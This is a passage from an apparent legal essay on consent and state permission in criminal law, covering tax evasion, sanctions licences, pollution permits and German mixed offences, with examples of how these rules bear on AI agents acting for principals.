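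Paying a builder in cash is legal in itself. A builder whose taxable turnover is below the registration threshold (£90,000 a year since April 2024) does not have to register for VAT, and if he hasn't registered, he can lawfully charge £1,000 in cash without adding VAT. A customer can also lawfully pay a registered builder in cash and get an invoice for £1,200. An AI agent looking for the cheapest quote therefore needs to find out why one is cheaper. A builder who says "No VAT because I'm not registered" is offering a lawful price if that is true, but one who says "£1,100 if we keep it off the books" is proposing a fraud.

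Some principals will object that the money was theirs to begin with. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick compared taxing people's earnings to forced labour, and someone who agrees with him may feel that the builder and his customer are only keeping their own property. Others reply that nobody has a complete claim to their income before tax, because the courts and contracts that make it possible depend on taxes. The customer's agreement makes no difference on either view, because the tax was already unjust if Nozick is right, and she had no power to release the builder from it if he is wrong.

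### Choosing to pay less tax

A principal is entitled to pay as little tax as the law allows, and an AI agent should follow the principal's wishes in this. In *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Duke of Westminster* (1936), the House of Lords held that people may arrange their affairs to reduce their tax. A British saver, for example, can put up to £20,000 a year into Individual Savings Accounts and pay no tax on the interest or gains. Parliament created the accounts for people to use, and a saver who uses them withholds no tax that she owes. She can decide whether to use them and how much risk to take with the money.

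Tax avoidance lies between such planning and evasion. It usually means following the letter of the law to get a result the legislature did not intend. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted to take 1,000 shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax on a dividend. She set up a new company, had the shares transferred to it, and dissolved it six days after creating it, so that the shares passed to her. The US Supreme Court agreed that taxpayers may use lawful means to reduce their taxes, but held that the new company had no business purpose. She had to pay the tax, but nobody accused her of a crime. The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, works in a similar way for taxes such as income tax, though not for VAT. HMRC can cancel the tax advantage of an abusive arrangement and, in some cases, charge a penalty.

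Evasion differs from a failed avoidance scheme mainly in its dishonesty. The tax authorities could see Gregory's transactions and dispute their effect, whereas the cash builder hides the transaction to prevent any dispute. A plan that works only if HMRC never learns of it is probably evasion. An agent that helps with an aggressive scheme should therefore report the scheme accurately on the return and warn its principal that the scheme may fail. The principal can accept the risk of losing an argument with the tax authority, including the risk of a penalty, because that risk is the principal's own.

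The term "wash sale" can mislead an agent because it has a different meaning in US tax law from the market offence. Suppose an investor sells 1,000 shares for $40 each that she bought for $50, then buys the same number back a week later at $41. The trades are real, and she has committed no offence. Because she bought within 30 days of the sale, she cannot deduct the $10,000 loss yet, and for tax purposes her new shares count as having cost $51 each. An agent that refused every order labelled a wash sale would block lawful trades like hers.

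### When a firm's AI agent helps

British law also holds firms responsible for people who help others to evade tax. Under Part 3 of the Criminal Finances Act 2017, in force since 30 September 2017, a company or partnership commits an offence if three things happen:

1. A taxpayer criminally evades tax.
2. A person "associated" with the firm, such as an employee or someone else who performs services for it, criminally helps while acting in that capacity.
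3. The firm fails to prevent that person from helping.

The firm can be convicted even if its directors knew nothing of the help or disapproved of it. It has a defence only if it had reasonable procedures to prevent such help, or if it was not reasonable to expect it to have any. The fine is unlimited. A parallel offence covers foreign taxes if the firm has a connection with the UK and the conduct would be criminal in both countries.

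Suppose an accountancy firm offers its clients an AI agent that keeps their books. The builder tells it to delete the record of the £1,100 job, and it does. A human bookkeeper who knowingly did this would have committed the second stage of the offence, and the firm would have to defend its procedures. But an AI agent is not a person in law, so it is hard to see how it could be an associated person or commit the crime of helping. If nobody at the firm knew, the offence as Parliament wrote it probably does not apply, even though the treasury has lost the same amount.

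The gap narrows when someone knows what the agent did. If an employee sees the deletion in a log and lets it stand to keep a good client, a prosecutor may be able to show that the employee helped, which would bring the firm back within the offence. The company that supplied the agent could also be an associated person if it performs services for the firm, though someone there would have to know what was going on. Managers cannot safely avoid finding out, because English courts can treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. Still, the law treats a careless firm better than it deserves, because if its staff honestly fail to look, there may be no human helper to identify. Parliament could remove that advantage by treating the acts of a firm's AI agent as those of an employee.

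A sensible firm will not rely on the gap. In its guidance on reasonable procedures, HMRC recommends that firms assess their risks, check the people who act for them, train staff and monitor the results. For an AI agent, this could mean testing whether it will delete an invoice on request, keeping records that a client cannot alter, and sending doubtful instructions to a named employee. Brokers have a more specific duty under Article 16 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which requires anyone who professionally arranges or executes trades to have systems for detecting suspicious orders and to report them to the regulator without delay. A broker whose AI agent carried out the six wash trades would have to report its customer, even if she had approved all of them.

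## Sanctions and pollution: permission that only the state can give

No private person can excuse a drug sale or a false share price for everyone else, but public authorities license hospitals to stock morphine and traders to stabilise the price of a new share issue. A licence does for a public interest roughly what consent does for a private one, since somebody with power over the interest allows an act that would otherwise be wrong. But the authority decides on the public's behalf and has only the powers the law gives it.

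### What a licence has to specify

A nod can be enough for consent, but a licence has to come from an authority with power to grant it, and it has to make clear who may act, what they may do, on what conditions and until when. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most American economic sanctions, which restrict dealings with particular countries, companies or people. Its *General License No. 135* (2026), which concerns Russian diesel, meets these requirements on a single page.

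| Question | Answer in General License 135 |
|---|---|
| Who grants it? | OFAC, over its director's signature, on 9 October 2026 |
| Who may use it? | Anyone whose transaction fits its terms |
| For which acts? | Selling, delivering, unloading or importing Russian diesel, where either of two sets of Russia sanctions regulations would otherwise prohibit it |
| What does it leave out? | Debits to accounts that Russia's central bank, National Wealth Fund or finance ministry holds at US financial institutions |
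| Until when? | 12:01 a.m. on 7 April 2027 |

An importer who buys Russian crude oil, or who unloads a cargo of diesel on 8 April 2027, gets no protection from this licence.

A person can consent for a silly reason and can usually withdraw consent for no reason. An authority has less freedom. Under section 49 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, it can revoke a lawful permit only on certain grounds, and it may have to compensate a holder who relied on the permit. American sanctions licences are less secure. Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026) reports that OFAC indefinitely suspended some of its general licences for Iran in August 2026 and suspended four more, for the aviation industry, two weeks later. A shipment that one of those licences covered in July could be illegal in September, even if the buyer and seller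 still wanted it.

### Activities to check and activities to prevent

German administrative lawyers distinguish two kinds of prohibition that a licence can lift. One is the "preventive ban with a reservation of permission" (*präventives Verbot mit Erlaubnisvorbehalt*), which covers activities that are acceptable in themselves but that an authority must check first. Building a house is the standard example. An owner whose plans comply with building law is entitled to a permit, even if the official dislikes the design.

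Under a "repressive ban with a reservation of exemption" (*repressives Verbot mit Befreiungsvorbehalt*), the law treats an activity as generally harmful and allows it only in unusual cases. Under section 3 of the Narcotics Act, the federal drugs authority may license dealings in substances such as LSD only in exceptional cases, for scientific or other purposes in the public interest. Applicants are not entitled to an exemption.

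Criminal lawyers commonly treat the two kinds of permission differently. A driving licence removes an element of the offence of driving without one, while an exemption from a repressive ban justifies an act that still meets the definition of the offence. This resembles the distinction between assent and consent, which also makes little difference to the verdict.

The distinction matters more when the principal does not yet have the permit. Suppose a factory owner tells his AI agent to start discharging waste water today because the application is in order and the authority is bound to approve it. If the ban is preventive, the authority may have to approve it, but the ban exists so that someone other than the owner checks the application. Most German writers on environmental crime hold that being eligible for a permit is no substitute for having one, although a minority would not punish someone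 whom the authority had no lawful ground to refuse. If the ban is repressive, even the minority's argument fails, because the owner cannot know that the authority would have agreed.

US sanctions on Iran are now clearly of the repressive kind. In *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), OFAC announced a "presumption of denial" for applications to deal with Iran, with exceptions where the law requires them and in circumstances such as a risk to life or environmental safety.

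### Permits obtained by lies or bribes

In German law a flawed permit normally remains effective until an authority or court sets it aside, so a firm can usually rely on a permit that an official granted by mistake. Section 330d of the Criminal Code makes an exception for environmental offences. Under that section, acting without a permit includes acting on one "secured by threats, bribery or collusion" or obtained through incorrect or incomplete statements (translation reproduced in The FCPA Database, 2017).

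Suppose a metal-plating firm declares that its waste water will carry 2 grams of nickel a day into a stream, though its own tests show 20. The authority grants the permit without requiring a filter. It has agreed only to the smaller discharge, so its decision doesn't cover the real one, just as a patient's consent to a small operation doesn't cover a large one.

Bribery is different because a bribed official may know exactly how much nickel is in the water. His permission is defective because he decides for his own benefit when his power exists only to serve the public. Collusion, in which the official and the applicant knowingly break the law together, has the same defect even if no money changes hands.

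Some German lawyers find it awkward that one branch of the law treats the discharge as permitted until somebody revokes the permit, while another punishes it as if the permit had never existed. The rule still seems justified, because otherwise a polluter could escape punishment by lying to get a permit. The EU adopted a similar rule in its 2024 environmental crime directive (Directive 2024/1203), which member states had to put into national law by 21 May 2026. The directive also denies protection to polluters whose permit is in manifest breach of the relevant legal requirements, even if nobody lied or paid a bribe to get it.

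An employee who opens the valve without knowing about the false figure lacks the intent that an intentional offence requires. An AI agent may have less excuse if it filled in the application and had the laboratory results in the same folder, because it then had the information to see that the permit was worthless.

### General and specific licences in US sanctions law

Most American sanctions programmes are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. According to Thompson Coburn's *Florida Athletic Prep School Settles with OFAC for $1.7 Million* (2026), a prohibited dealing stays prohibited unless OFAC has authorised it by a general or specific licence or an exemption applies. A general licence, such as the one for diesel, covers everyone who meets its terms. A specific licence is a written authorisation for one applicant to carry out a proposed transaction or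 set of transactions. Congress creates the exemptions. For example, it has barred the President from using IEEPA to ban books and films.

A general licence lifts only the prohibitions it names. Mondaq's *OFAC Issues General License 135 Authorizing Transactions Involving Russian-Origin Diesel Fuel* gives the example of a trading partner whom OFAC has sanctioned under both a Russian and an Iranian programme. The diesel licence covers only the Russian sanctions, so the sale remains illegal.

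Civil liability does not depend on fault. Friling Law's *OFAC Enforcement* (2026) explains that a company may owe a civil penalty even if it did not know it was violating sanctions, whereas a criminal conviction under IEEPA requires wilfulness. Mondaq's *OFAC Creates Unified Sanctions Penalties Regulations* sets out the maximum penalties under rules that took effect on 25 September 2026. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction. An individual who violates sanctions wilfully faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

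Automation makes strict liability more likely to matter. In October 2026 Bank of America agreed to pay $11,662,930 to settle 475 apparent violations, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026). One of four causes was a system, introduced in May 2021, that used another company's directory to choose intermediary banks for cross-border payments. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the directory still listed banks that OFAC had blocked, meaning that Americans generally may not deal with them. The software could therefore route a customer's ordinary payment through a forbidden bank. Legal 500's *U.S. Government Continues To Signal Sanctions Enforcement As A Priority* (2026) notes that OFAC considered the bank's violations non-egregious. By contrast, in a criminal case from the same week, an arms dealer got five years in prison for trying to broker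 North Korean missiles, although the sale fell through in a dispute over the price.

US persons also must not facilitate other people's prohibited deals. Suppose a buyer in Tehran emails a company in Texas to ask for 40 pumps worth $80,000. The owner knows that he can't sell them without a licence, so he tells his AI agent to decline and pass the inquiry on to a friend's firm in Istanbul, which is not subject to the American ban. The buyer, the owner and the friend are all happy with this. But under the US regulations on Iran, an American who refers an order he could not fill himself to a foreign company is facilitating the deal, so forwarding the email is itself a violation. The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Twice the value of the pumps is $160,000, so the maximum here is $377,700. An agent that checked only for sales by its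 principal would miss this violation.

### A property executive in Syria

In February 2026 OFAC (2026) announced a settlement with an unnamed naturalised American. While living outside the United States, the person was an executive and board member of four Syrian companies that built and ran luxury housing estates. Between January 2018 and December 2021 the executive signed the companies' financial statements, approved their expenses and supervised the collection of service fees. American sanctions at the time forbade US persons to export services to Syria, and the executive stopped only after receiving a subpoena.

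The companies wanted the services and the executive wanted to provide them, but this did not count as mitigation. The sanctions were meant to keep such work from benefiting the Syrian economy under Bashar al-Assad, and OFAC treated that benefit as an aggravating factor. One manager's services did little to keep Assad in power, but sanctions, like limits on river pollution, work only if most people observe them.

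OFAC counted 20 apparent violations and set the base penalty at $7,554,000, or $377,700 for each. The executive settled for half, $3,777,000. This was a civil settlement, so no court decided whether the executive had broken the law.

By the time of the settlement, the United States had lifted its general sanctions on Syria, and most of the same work would have been legal for an American. OFAC said the later change was no defence and warned people not to "read the tea leaves" and act early. As with private consent, approval given after the act does not excuse it. An AI agent whose principal has heard that sanctions are about to end should wait until they do.

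### The EU's minimum penalties

National authorities can also license exceptions to EU sanctions. Under Regulation 269/2014, for instance, an authority may release some of a sanctioned person's frozen money to pay for food, rent or medicine. Member states used to punish violations very differently, and in some a violation could bring only an administrative fine.

Directive 2024/1226 requires every member state it binds to treat a list of intentional sanctions violations as crimes. They had until 20 May 2025 to adopt the laws. The list includes making money available to a sanctioned person, hiding that person's ownership of assets, and breaching the conditions of a licence. For most of the serious offences involving at least €100,000, the maximum prison sentence must be at least five years. For most offences, the maximum fine for companies must be at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million.

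The directive is more lenient than American civil enforcement in some respects. It requires intent, but serious negligence is enough for trade in military goods and in "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Member states may leave many violations worth less than €10,000 to administrative law, and the directive does not require them to punish impartial humanitarian aid. A sale worth €8,000 may therefore be prohibited in a member state without being a crime there, so an AI agent should not assume that a sale is allowed because it falls below the criminal threshold.

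### The landowner's permission and the regulator's permit

Suppose a brewery in England wants to send its washing water to a river through a pipe across a neighbour's meadow. The neighbour can allow the pipe in return for £2,000 a year, and without her agreement the brewery would be trespassing. But she has no say over what the brewery puts into the river. For that, the brewery generally needs a permit from the Environment Agency under the Environmental Permitting (England and Wales) Regulations 2016. The permit might allow 30 cubic metres a day and limit how dirty the water is.

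This permit was long known in English law as a "discharge consent". The Rivers (Prevention of Pollution) Act 1951 required the "consent" of a public river board for new discharges, and the term stayed in use until environmental permits replaced it in April 2010. Existing consents automatically became permits, so a factory may still rely on an old document headed "consent". An AI agent that finds the word in a file has to check who signed, because the river board's successor could license the discharge but the owner of the riverbank could not.

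Germany's Federal Water Act is even more explicit about the landowner. Section 4 provides that nobody can own groundwater, and that owning land does not entitle a person to use water in ways that require a permit. In 1981 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the separation of groundwater from land ownership in a case about a man who wanted to dig for gravel below the water table on his own land. The farmer who accepts drums of solvent therefore has no more power than a passer-by over the water under her field.

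A household in England may discharge up to 2 cubic metres of treated sewage a day into the ground, or 5 into flowing water, without an individual permit if it follows published conditions called the general binding rules. As with an American general licence, anyone who meets the conditions can rely on them without applying.

A permit protects its holder only within its terms. Southern Water had permits for its treatment works, but between 2010 and 2015 it made thousands of sewage discharges that those permits did not allow. In 2021 a court fined the company a record £90 million after it pleaded guilty to 51 pollution offences.

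A permit also does not remove private rights. In *Barr v Biffa Waste* (2012), 152 households in Hertfordshire sued over the smell from a landfill site. The operator argued that its waste permit should defeat the claim, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. The state may license an activity for the public, but that does not give away a neighbour's right to sit in her garden without a foul smell. The legislature can remove such a right only by statute.

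### When an official's word is enough

In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission investigating "un-American activities" led several witnesses to believe that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. But an Ohio statute gave witnesses immunity from prosecution, which took away their right to refuse, and Ohio prosecuted them for not answering. The US Supreme Court reversed three witnesses' convictions because a state that punishes people for doing what it told them they could do is in effect entrapping them.

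The Supreme Court applied the idea to pollution in *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973). In August 1970 the company discharged industrial waste into the Monongahela River without a permit. The Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 prohibited this, but the Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the Act, had for years published regulations suggesting that the Act covered only waste that obstructed shipping. The Corps also had no formal programme for issuing permits at the time.

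The Supreme Court held that the discharge was illegal without a permit, even though no permit programme existed. It also held that the company should have had the chance to prove that the Corps's regulations had misled it, in which case convicting it would be unfair. The mistaken regulations could therefore excuse the company for what it had already done without making the discharge lawful. Once the company knew the discharge was illegal, it could not have relied on the old regulations to continue.

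American courts keep this defence narrow. The official must have authority over the law in question and must have told the defendant that the conduct was legal. The defendant's reliance must also have been reasonable, which usually means having disclosed all the relevant facts first. An English court may instead stop the prosecution as an abuse of process. In a 1997 case the High Court ruled that a London council should not have prosecuted an advertising firm, Postermobile, for putting up hoardings after the council's planning officers had told the firm it needed no permission. German law reaches similar results through section 17 of the Criminal Code, which excuses an unavoidable mistake about the law. A person who asks the competent authority and gets a wrong answer has a good claim to that excuse, unlike the theologian who brought pentobarbital into Germany without asking.

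All of these rules exist to protect people from unfair punishment. An AI agent does not face punishment, so the rules matter less than they seem to for an agent designed to follow the law. An AI henchman would care whether an official's email could keep its principal out of prison, but a law-following AI should ask whether the email shows that the act is lawful. Such an email is often good evidence, particularly if the competent authority considered a full account of the facts before answering. It is not good evidence if the agent can see that the official overlooked a statute, even though the principal might still be able to use it as a defence in court.

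### Permission from the wrong government

The permission may also come from an official of the wrong government. In *United States v. Etheridge* (1991), a state judge in Virginia had told a man with felony convictions that he could have a gun for hunting. A federal appeals court upheld his federal conviction for possessing firearms because a state judge could not speak for the United States about federal law.

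*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) shows that even a US state cannot give permission for something federal law prohibits. Diane Monson grew six cannabis plants at home in California, where state law allowed patients to use the drug on a doctor's recommendation. When county deputies and federal agents came to her home in August 2002, the deputies concluded that her plants were legal under state law. After a three-hour stand-off, the federal agents seized and destroyed all six. Monson and another patient, Angel Raich, sued to stop the federal government from enforcing its ban against them. The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three, holding that Congress could prohibit even home-grown cannabis for personal medical use because many such plants together could affect the national market.

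In practice, a state's permission can still greatly reduce a patient's risk of federal prosecution, though it is not a licence under federal law. In December 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states carrying out their medical cannabis laws, and it has renewed the restriction repeatedly. A federal appeal court held in 2016 that this could block the prosecution of people who fully complied with those laws. It also stressed that their conduct remained a federal offence and that Congress could restore the money at any time.

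Two branches of the same government can also disagree, as they have over Russian diesel. OFAC's licence lifts prohibitions in two sets of its own regulations, but a separate statute, the Ending Importation of Russian Oil Act of 2022, also bans such imports. Fischler reports in *Senators blast Trump’s import of Russian diesel as illegal* that the President may end that ban after consulting Congress if Russia has withdrawn from Ukraine, recognised its right to independence and ceased to be an immediate threat to any NATO member. Congressman Lloyd Doggett (2026), whose name is on the Act, called the diesel deal a direct violation of it.

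On 24 October 2026 six senators and a representative, from both parties, warned banks, ports and fuel distributors by letter that relying on the licence could lead to criminal charges. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) describes the letters as unusual and notes that the licence does not mention the 2022 Act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said anyone in Congress who thinks an old law prohibits the deal is wrong. CBS News' *Russian diesel tankers blocked from New Jersey port* reports that New Jersey's governor nevertheless warned her state's port authorities against letting the tankers dock, and that at least some of the fuel went to Brazil.

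The Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026 requires sanctions on certain people who do business in Russia, but it expressly lets the President waive most of its provisions in the national interest. Legal 500's *OFAC Update* (2026) reports that President Trump used this waiver on 16 October, two days before the sanctions were due to start. Even critics of the decision could hardly say he lacked the power to make it, because Congress had expressly granted it.

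The lawmakers have the better argument on the wording of the diesel licence, since it refers only to the two sets of regulations. A distributor that bought the fuel might still have a defence of official reliance, helped by Bessent's public statement. An AI agent asked to order a cargo would need to know whether the 2022 Act still applies, which it could not learn from the licence alone. It should tell its principal that this is in dispute.

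### Crimes that a statute authorises

States sometimes go further and authorise criminal acts. A police informant in a drug gang may have to carry cocaine to keep the gang's trust. In the United Kingdom, the Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021 lets designated officials authorise crimes by undercover officers and informants. It covers the police, the intelligence services, the tax authority and the Environment Agency.

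The official must believe that the conduct is necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting crime or preventing disorder, or for the country's economic well-being. The conduct must also be proportionate to its aim, and the official must consider whether a lawful method would work instead. An independent Judicial Commissioner must receive notice of the authorisation within seven days. Conduct within the authorisation's terms is then lawful for all purposes. An informant authorised to deliver one parcel of cocaine commits no crime by delivering it, but he does if he sells a few grams of it for himself.

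Before the Act, the Security Service, MI5, relied on internal guidelines to let its agents take part in crimes. In December 2019 a tribunal held by three votes to two that MI5 had the power to do this, but its permission gave agents no immunity from prosecution. A senior official's approval could help persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges, but only Parliament could make the conduct lawful.

Opponents of the 2021 Act objected that it does not list crimes, such as murder or torture, that no official may authorise. The government answered that human rights law already sets limits, and that criminal gangs could use a published list to test suspected informants. Either way, the Act shows how much a legislature can require even when it wants officials to be able to permit crimes. The Act concerns human sources, whom it defines as persons, so an officer who tells an AI agent to pose as a drug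 buyer probably cannot get an authorisation for the agent itself. An authorisation for the officer might cover what he does through the agent.

### When the principal is an official

An AI agent may work for a ministry, a police force or a regulator. An order from such a principal is not necessarily the state's permission, even though the principal appears to speak for the public whose interest is at stake.

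Suppose an American colonel tells an AI agent to pay $40,000 to a foreign builder whom OFAC has sanctioned. Several sanctions programmes contain a general licence for the official business of the US government, so the payment may well be lawful if the builder is repairing an embassy wall. The permission would come from the licence rather than the colonel's rank, because the government has had to license even its own employees. If the builder is repairing the colonel's holiday home, the licence doesn't apply, even if the colonel gives the order in the same words.

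An official can also work for the right authority and still lack the power to give permission. A junior inspector at the Environment Agency might tell the agency's AI agent to let a factory exceed its permit over the weekend. The agency has a set procedure for changing permits, and the inspector's message does not follow it. The state has given permission only if a law allows someone to lift the prohibition and that person has decided to lift it under that law, so an official's order is not enough by itself.

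The US Supreme Court applied this principle to an embargo in *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The government's instructions to its captains also covered ships sailing from French ports, and Captain George Little seized a ship that had left one in the Caribbean. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that he had at first wanted to excuse a captain who had obeyed orders. But the Court held that the instructions could not legalise a seizure that Congress had not authorised. Little had to pay damages, and Congress later reimbursed him.

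A captain in Little's position had a personal reason to check his orders against the statute, because he could have to pay damages. An AI agent has no such reason, and the officials who use it may be hard to sue because, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, immunity doctrines often protect both government employees and the state. They think the case for law-following AI is strongest where agents exercise government power, and they suggest that anyone who wants to deploy an agent there should first have to show that it will refuse unlawful orders.

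## Offences that protect a person and the public at once

Some criminal offences, called mixed offences, protect an individual's interest and a public interest in a single provision. A landfill also affects both kinds of interest. A permit does not take away the neighbours' right to sit outside without a foul smell, and the neighbours cannot grant the permit. If the individual consents to a mixed offence, only the public interest is still at stake, and lawyers disagree about whether that is enough for the offence to apply.

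On the either-interest reading, injury to either interest completes the offence, so the individual's consent does not excuse the act. On the both-interests reading, the offence requires injury to both the individual and the public, so no such offence is committed if the individual consents, although a lesser offence that protects only the public may still apply.

### Taking the blame for someone else's speeding

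Section 164 of the German Criminal Code sets a maximum of five years in prison for knowingly making a false accusation against another person to an authority in order to bring about proceedings against them. Heinrich (2025) writes in *Falsche Verdächtigung, § 164 StGB* that the offence protects both the authorities' interest in not being misled into pointless work and the accused person's interest in not facing unjustified prosecution.

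Böse (2018), in *Bestimmen eines Anderen zur Selbstbezichtigung einer Verkehrsordnungswidrigkeit*, discusses a case in which the accused person had agreed to the accusation. A speed camera photographed a woman driving too fast. On her lawyer's advice, she persuaded a woman who looked much like her to identify herself to the authority as the driver. They planned to reveal the truth once it was too late to fine the real driver.

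The second woman had accused only herself, and section 164 requires an accusation against "another" person. In 2015 a panel of the Stuttgart appeal court nevertheless held that the driver had committed the offence by using the second woman as her instrument. The panel reasoned that the second woman's agreement did not excuse the driver, because section 164 also protects the administration of justice, and she could not waive that protection. In 2017 a different panel of the same court refused to open a trial against the lawyer for inciting the driver. It reasoned that the second woman had acted freely and known all the facts, so the driver had not committed a crime through her, and that the legislature would have to close any gap this left in the law.

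The 2017 panel did not need to decide what effect consent has. If the driver had filled in the form herself and named the other woman with her agreement, she would have accused another person, and her guilt would have depended on the effect of that consent. She would be guilty on the prevailing view, which follows a decision of the Federal Court of Justice (BGHSt 5, 66). Rath reaches the same conclusion in *Falsche Verdächtigung*, reasoning that nobody can consent to the offence because harm to either interest completes it.

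Böse prefers the both-interests reading, and his best argument compares section 164 with section 145d. Section 145d protects only the public, by punishing people who invent a crime or mislead the authorities about who took part in one. It carries a maximum sentence of three years and does not cover regulatory offences such as speeding, while section 164 covers them and carries a maximum sentence of five years. Böse thinks only the burden on the accused person can explain section 164's wider scope and heavier penalty, so part of the wrong is missing if she has agreed to bear that burden. On his reading, an agreed false accusation of a hit-and-run would still be punishable under section 145d by up to three years, but an agreed false accusation of speeding would not be a crime.

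*Falsche Anschuldigung und Vortäuschung einer Straftat* goes further and argues that section 164 should protect only the accused person. On this account, lawyers added the public interest so that the offence would still apply when the accused had agreed to the false accusation, for example to embarrass the police. Two such different interests give judges little guidance, and section 145d already protects the authorities.

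The either-interest reading has one clear advantage, which is that it covers lies told to foreign authorities. If a man in Munich lies to the French police about his neighbour, he does not harm German justice, but the neighbour may spend a night in a cell. German courts can punish the man under section 164 only if harm to the neighbour is enough by itself. It seems to follow that the neighbour's consent should excuse this lie even on the prevailing view, since it would then injure neither interest.

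A German decision from 2025, *Aufhebung einer Verurteilung wegen falscher Verdächtigung*, is weak evidence for critics of the prevailing view. It holds that accusing a dead or invented person falls outside section 164, even if officials waste effort on the accusation. If harm to the authorities were enough for the offence, one might expect that effort to count. But the word "another" in section 164 is a simpler explanation for the result.

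Austrian courts have had the same argument about their own offence of false accusation. In a decision published by JUSLINE, one court rejected earlier rulings that the accused person's agreement excused the accuser. It held that the offence mainly protects criminal justice, and that no individual can waive that protection.

The question does not arise in English law, because the usual charge, perverting the course of justice, protects only the public. In 2013 the former cabinet minister Chris Huhne and his former wife, Vicky Pryce, each received eight months in prison because she had accepted penalty points for his speeding ten years earlier. Her agreement excused neither of them and made her a defendant too. If the manager of a haulage firm tells an AI agent to enter the name of a colleague who has "agreed to take the points", the agent should refuse in both England and Germany. In Germany,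 the manager's best defence depends on an interpretation of the law that the courts have not adopted.

### The passenger who knew the driver was drunk

The dispute over section 315c and the drunk driver's willing passenger has the same structure. The section also covers drivers who are unfit for other reasons or who commit one of several listed errors, and danger to valuable property is enough for the offence. In a teaching sheet, Heinrich (2025) describes a man who sets off home from a disco with a blood alcohol level of 2.0 per mille. A drinking companion who knows how drunk he is asks for a lift. The car leaves the road and hits a tree, and the companion is unhurt.

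The driver is guilty of drunk driving under section 316 in any case and faces up to one year in prison. If the danger to his companion counts, section 315c raises the maximum to two years, or to five if he endangered the companion intentionally.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice counts danger to a passenger towards the offence even if the passenger agreed to the risk (BGHSt 23, 261). The reasoning is that the passenger represents everyone else the driver might have hit. The law requires danger to a particular person only to limit the offence to serious cases, and the passenger's agreement does not reduce the danger to others.

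Critics answer by pointing to the wording and history of section 315c. Unlike section 315b, on dangerous interference with traffic, it does not mention the safety of road traffic, and the legislature deleted an earlier requirement of "common danger" from it. Apart from drunk driving, the conduct it lists is criminal only once someone or something is in danger. Critics conclude that this danger is the core of the offence, which is missing if the only person in danger accepted the risk.

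Some writers take a middle position, under which consent counts only if another criminal offence still protects the public. The drunk driver's companion could consent to the danger, because section 316 would still apply. But if a sober driver overtakes on a blind bend, only a regulatory fine would remain, so his passenger's consent would not count. Heinrich records the objection that this is arbitrary. The two passengers may have accepted the same risk, and it is hard to see why the validity of their consent should depend on how the legislature punishes driving that endangers nobody.

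The critics seem to have the better argument in the drunk-driving case. Section 316 already punishes the danger to everyone else on the road, so the heavier penalty has to rest on some additional danger, and the only one is to a passenger who chose to get in. The courts' view is easier to apply, though, because judges need not work out what the passenger understood at the time.

Austrian law gives the passenger's consent more weight in principle, but courts do not readily infer it. According to a decision on JUSLINE, implied consent to being endangered can excuse the endangerment, but not a resulting injury. In OGH (1981), the Austrian Supreme Court held that riding in a drunk driver's car does not by itself imply such consent.

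### A race near Lake Constance

One German case shows what happens when the same act is charged under a mixed offence and under an offence that protects only individuals. On 30 March 2007 a tuned VW Golf and a Porsche raced on a dual carriageway near Lake Constance. A friend in the passenger seat of the Golf filmed the race and gave the starting signal by hand. The two drivers simultaneously overtook an Opel carrying four people, which put three cars side by side in two lanes, with about 30 centimetres between the Golf and the Porsche. The Golf ran onto the grass and crashed, and the friend died.

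The trial court convicted both drivers of endangering road traffic, but not of negligent homicide. It reasoned that the friends had taken turns driving in earlier races, so the passenger who died had in effect endangered himself. BGH (2008) disagreed and added the homicide conviction, because only the drivers had controlled the speed and steering, and the passenger could do nothing to save himself once the overtaking began. The court then considered what effect his consent had under each kind of offence.

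| Offence | What it protects | Effect of the passenger's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Endangering road traffic | Individuals and road safety in general | None |
| Negligent injury | The injured person only | Can justify the act, except where there is a concrete danger of death |
| Negligent homicide | The dead person only | Subject to the same limit, so it failed here |

The conviction for endangering road traffic rested on the danger to the four people in the Opel, who had not agreed to it, not on the danger to the willing passenger. An agreement among the participants therefore could not have excused the drivers, even on the critics' reading of section 315c. A second passenger, who had filmed from the Porsche, was guilty of aiding the offence.

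The classification of an offence can also change while its wording stays the same. In the 1950s the court treated consent to a deadly risk as irrelevant to negligent homicide because the law protected life for the public's sake too. By 2008 it classed negligent homicide as an offence that protects only individuals, though it still relied partly on a general interest in preserving life to justify limiting consent where there was a danger of death.

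### Two people who agree to fight

English judges have relied on a general interest of this kind to limit when people can consent to a fight. In *R v Coney* (1882), two men had fought for money in a roped ring near Ascot, and the Crown prosecuted three spectators for aiding an assault. The court quashed the spectators' convictions because merely watching did not prove that they had encouraged the fight. But the judges agreed that the fight was unlawful even though both men had consented to it.

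The judges gave two kinds of reason. Lord Coleridge, the Chief Justice, held that the fighters' consent could not take away the Crown's right to keep the peace. Prize fights drew crowds, gambling and disorder, so this reason concerns people outside the ring. Mr Justice Stephen agreed about the disorder, but added that it was against the public interest for the fighters to endanger their own lives and health, which is a reason to protect them from their own decision.

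The difference mattered in *Attorney General's Reference (No 6 of 1980)*. Two youths, aged 18 and 17, quarrelled in a street and agreed to settle it with their fists. The younger one had a bleeding nose and a bruised face afterwards. The jury acquitted the other, and the Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law. Lord Lane answered that it is not in the public interest for people to cause each other actual bodily harm "for no good reason". Most fights are therefore unlawful despite consent, but properly conducted sport and reasonable surgery remain lawful. He also held that the same rule applies whether the fight is in public or in private.

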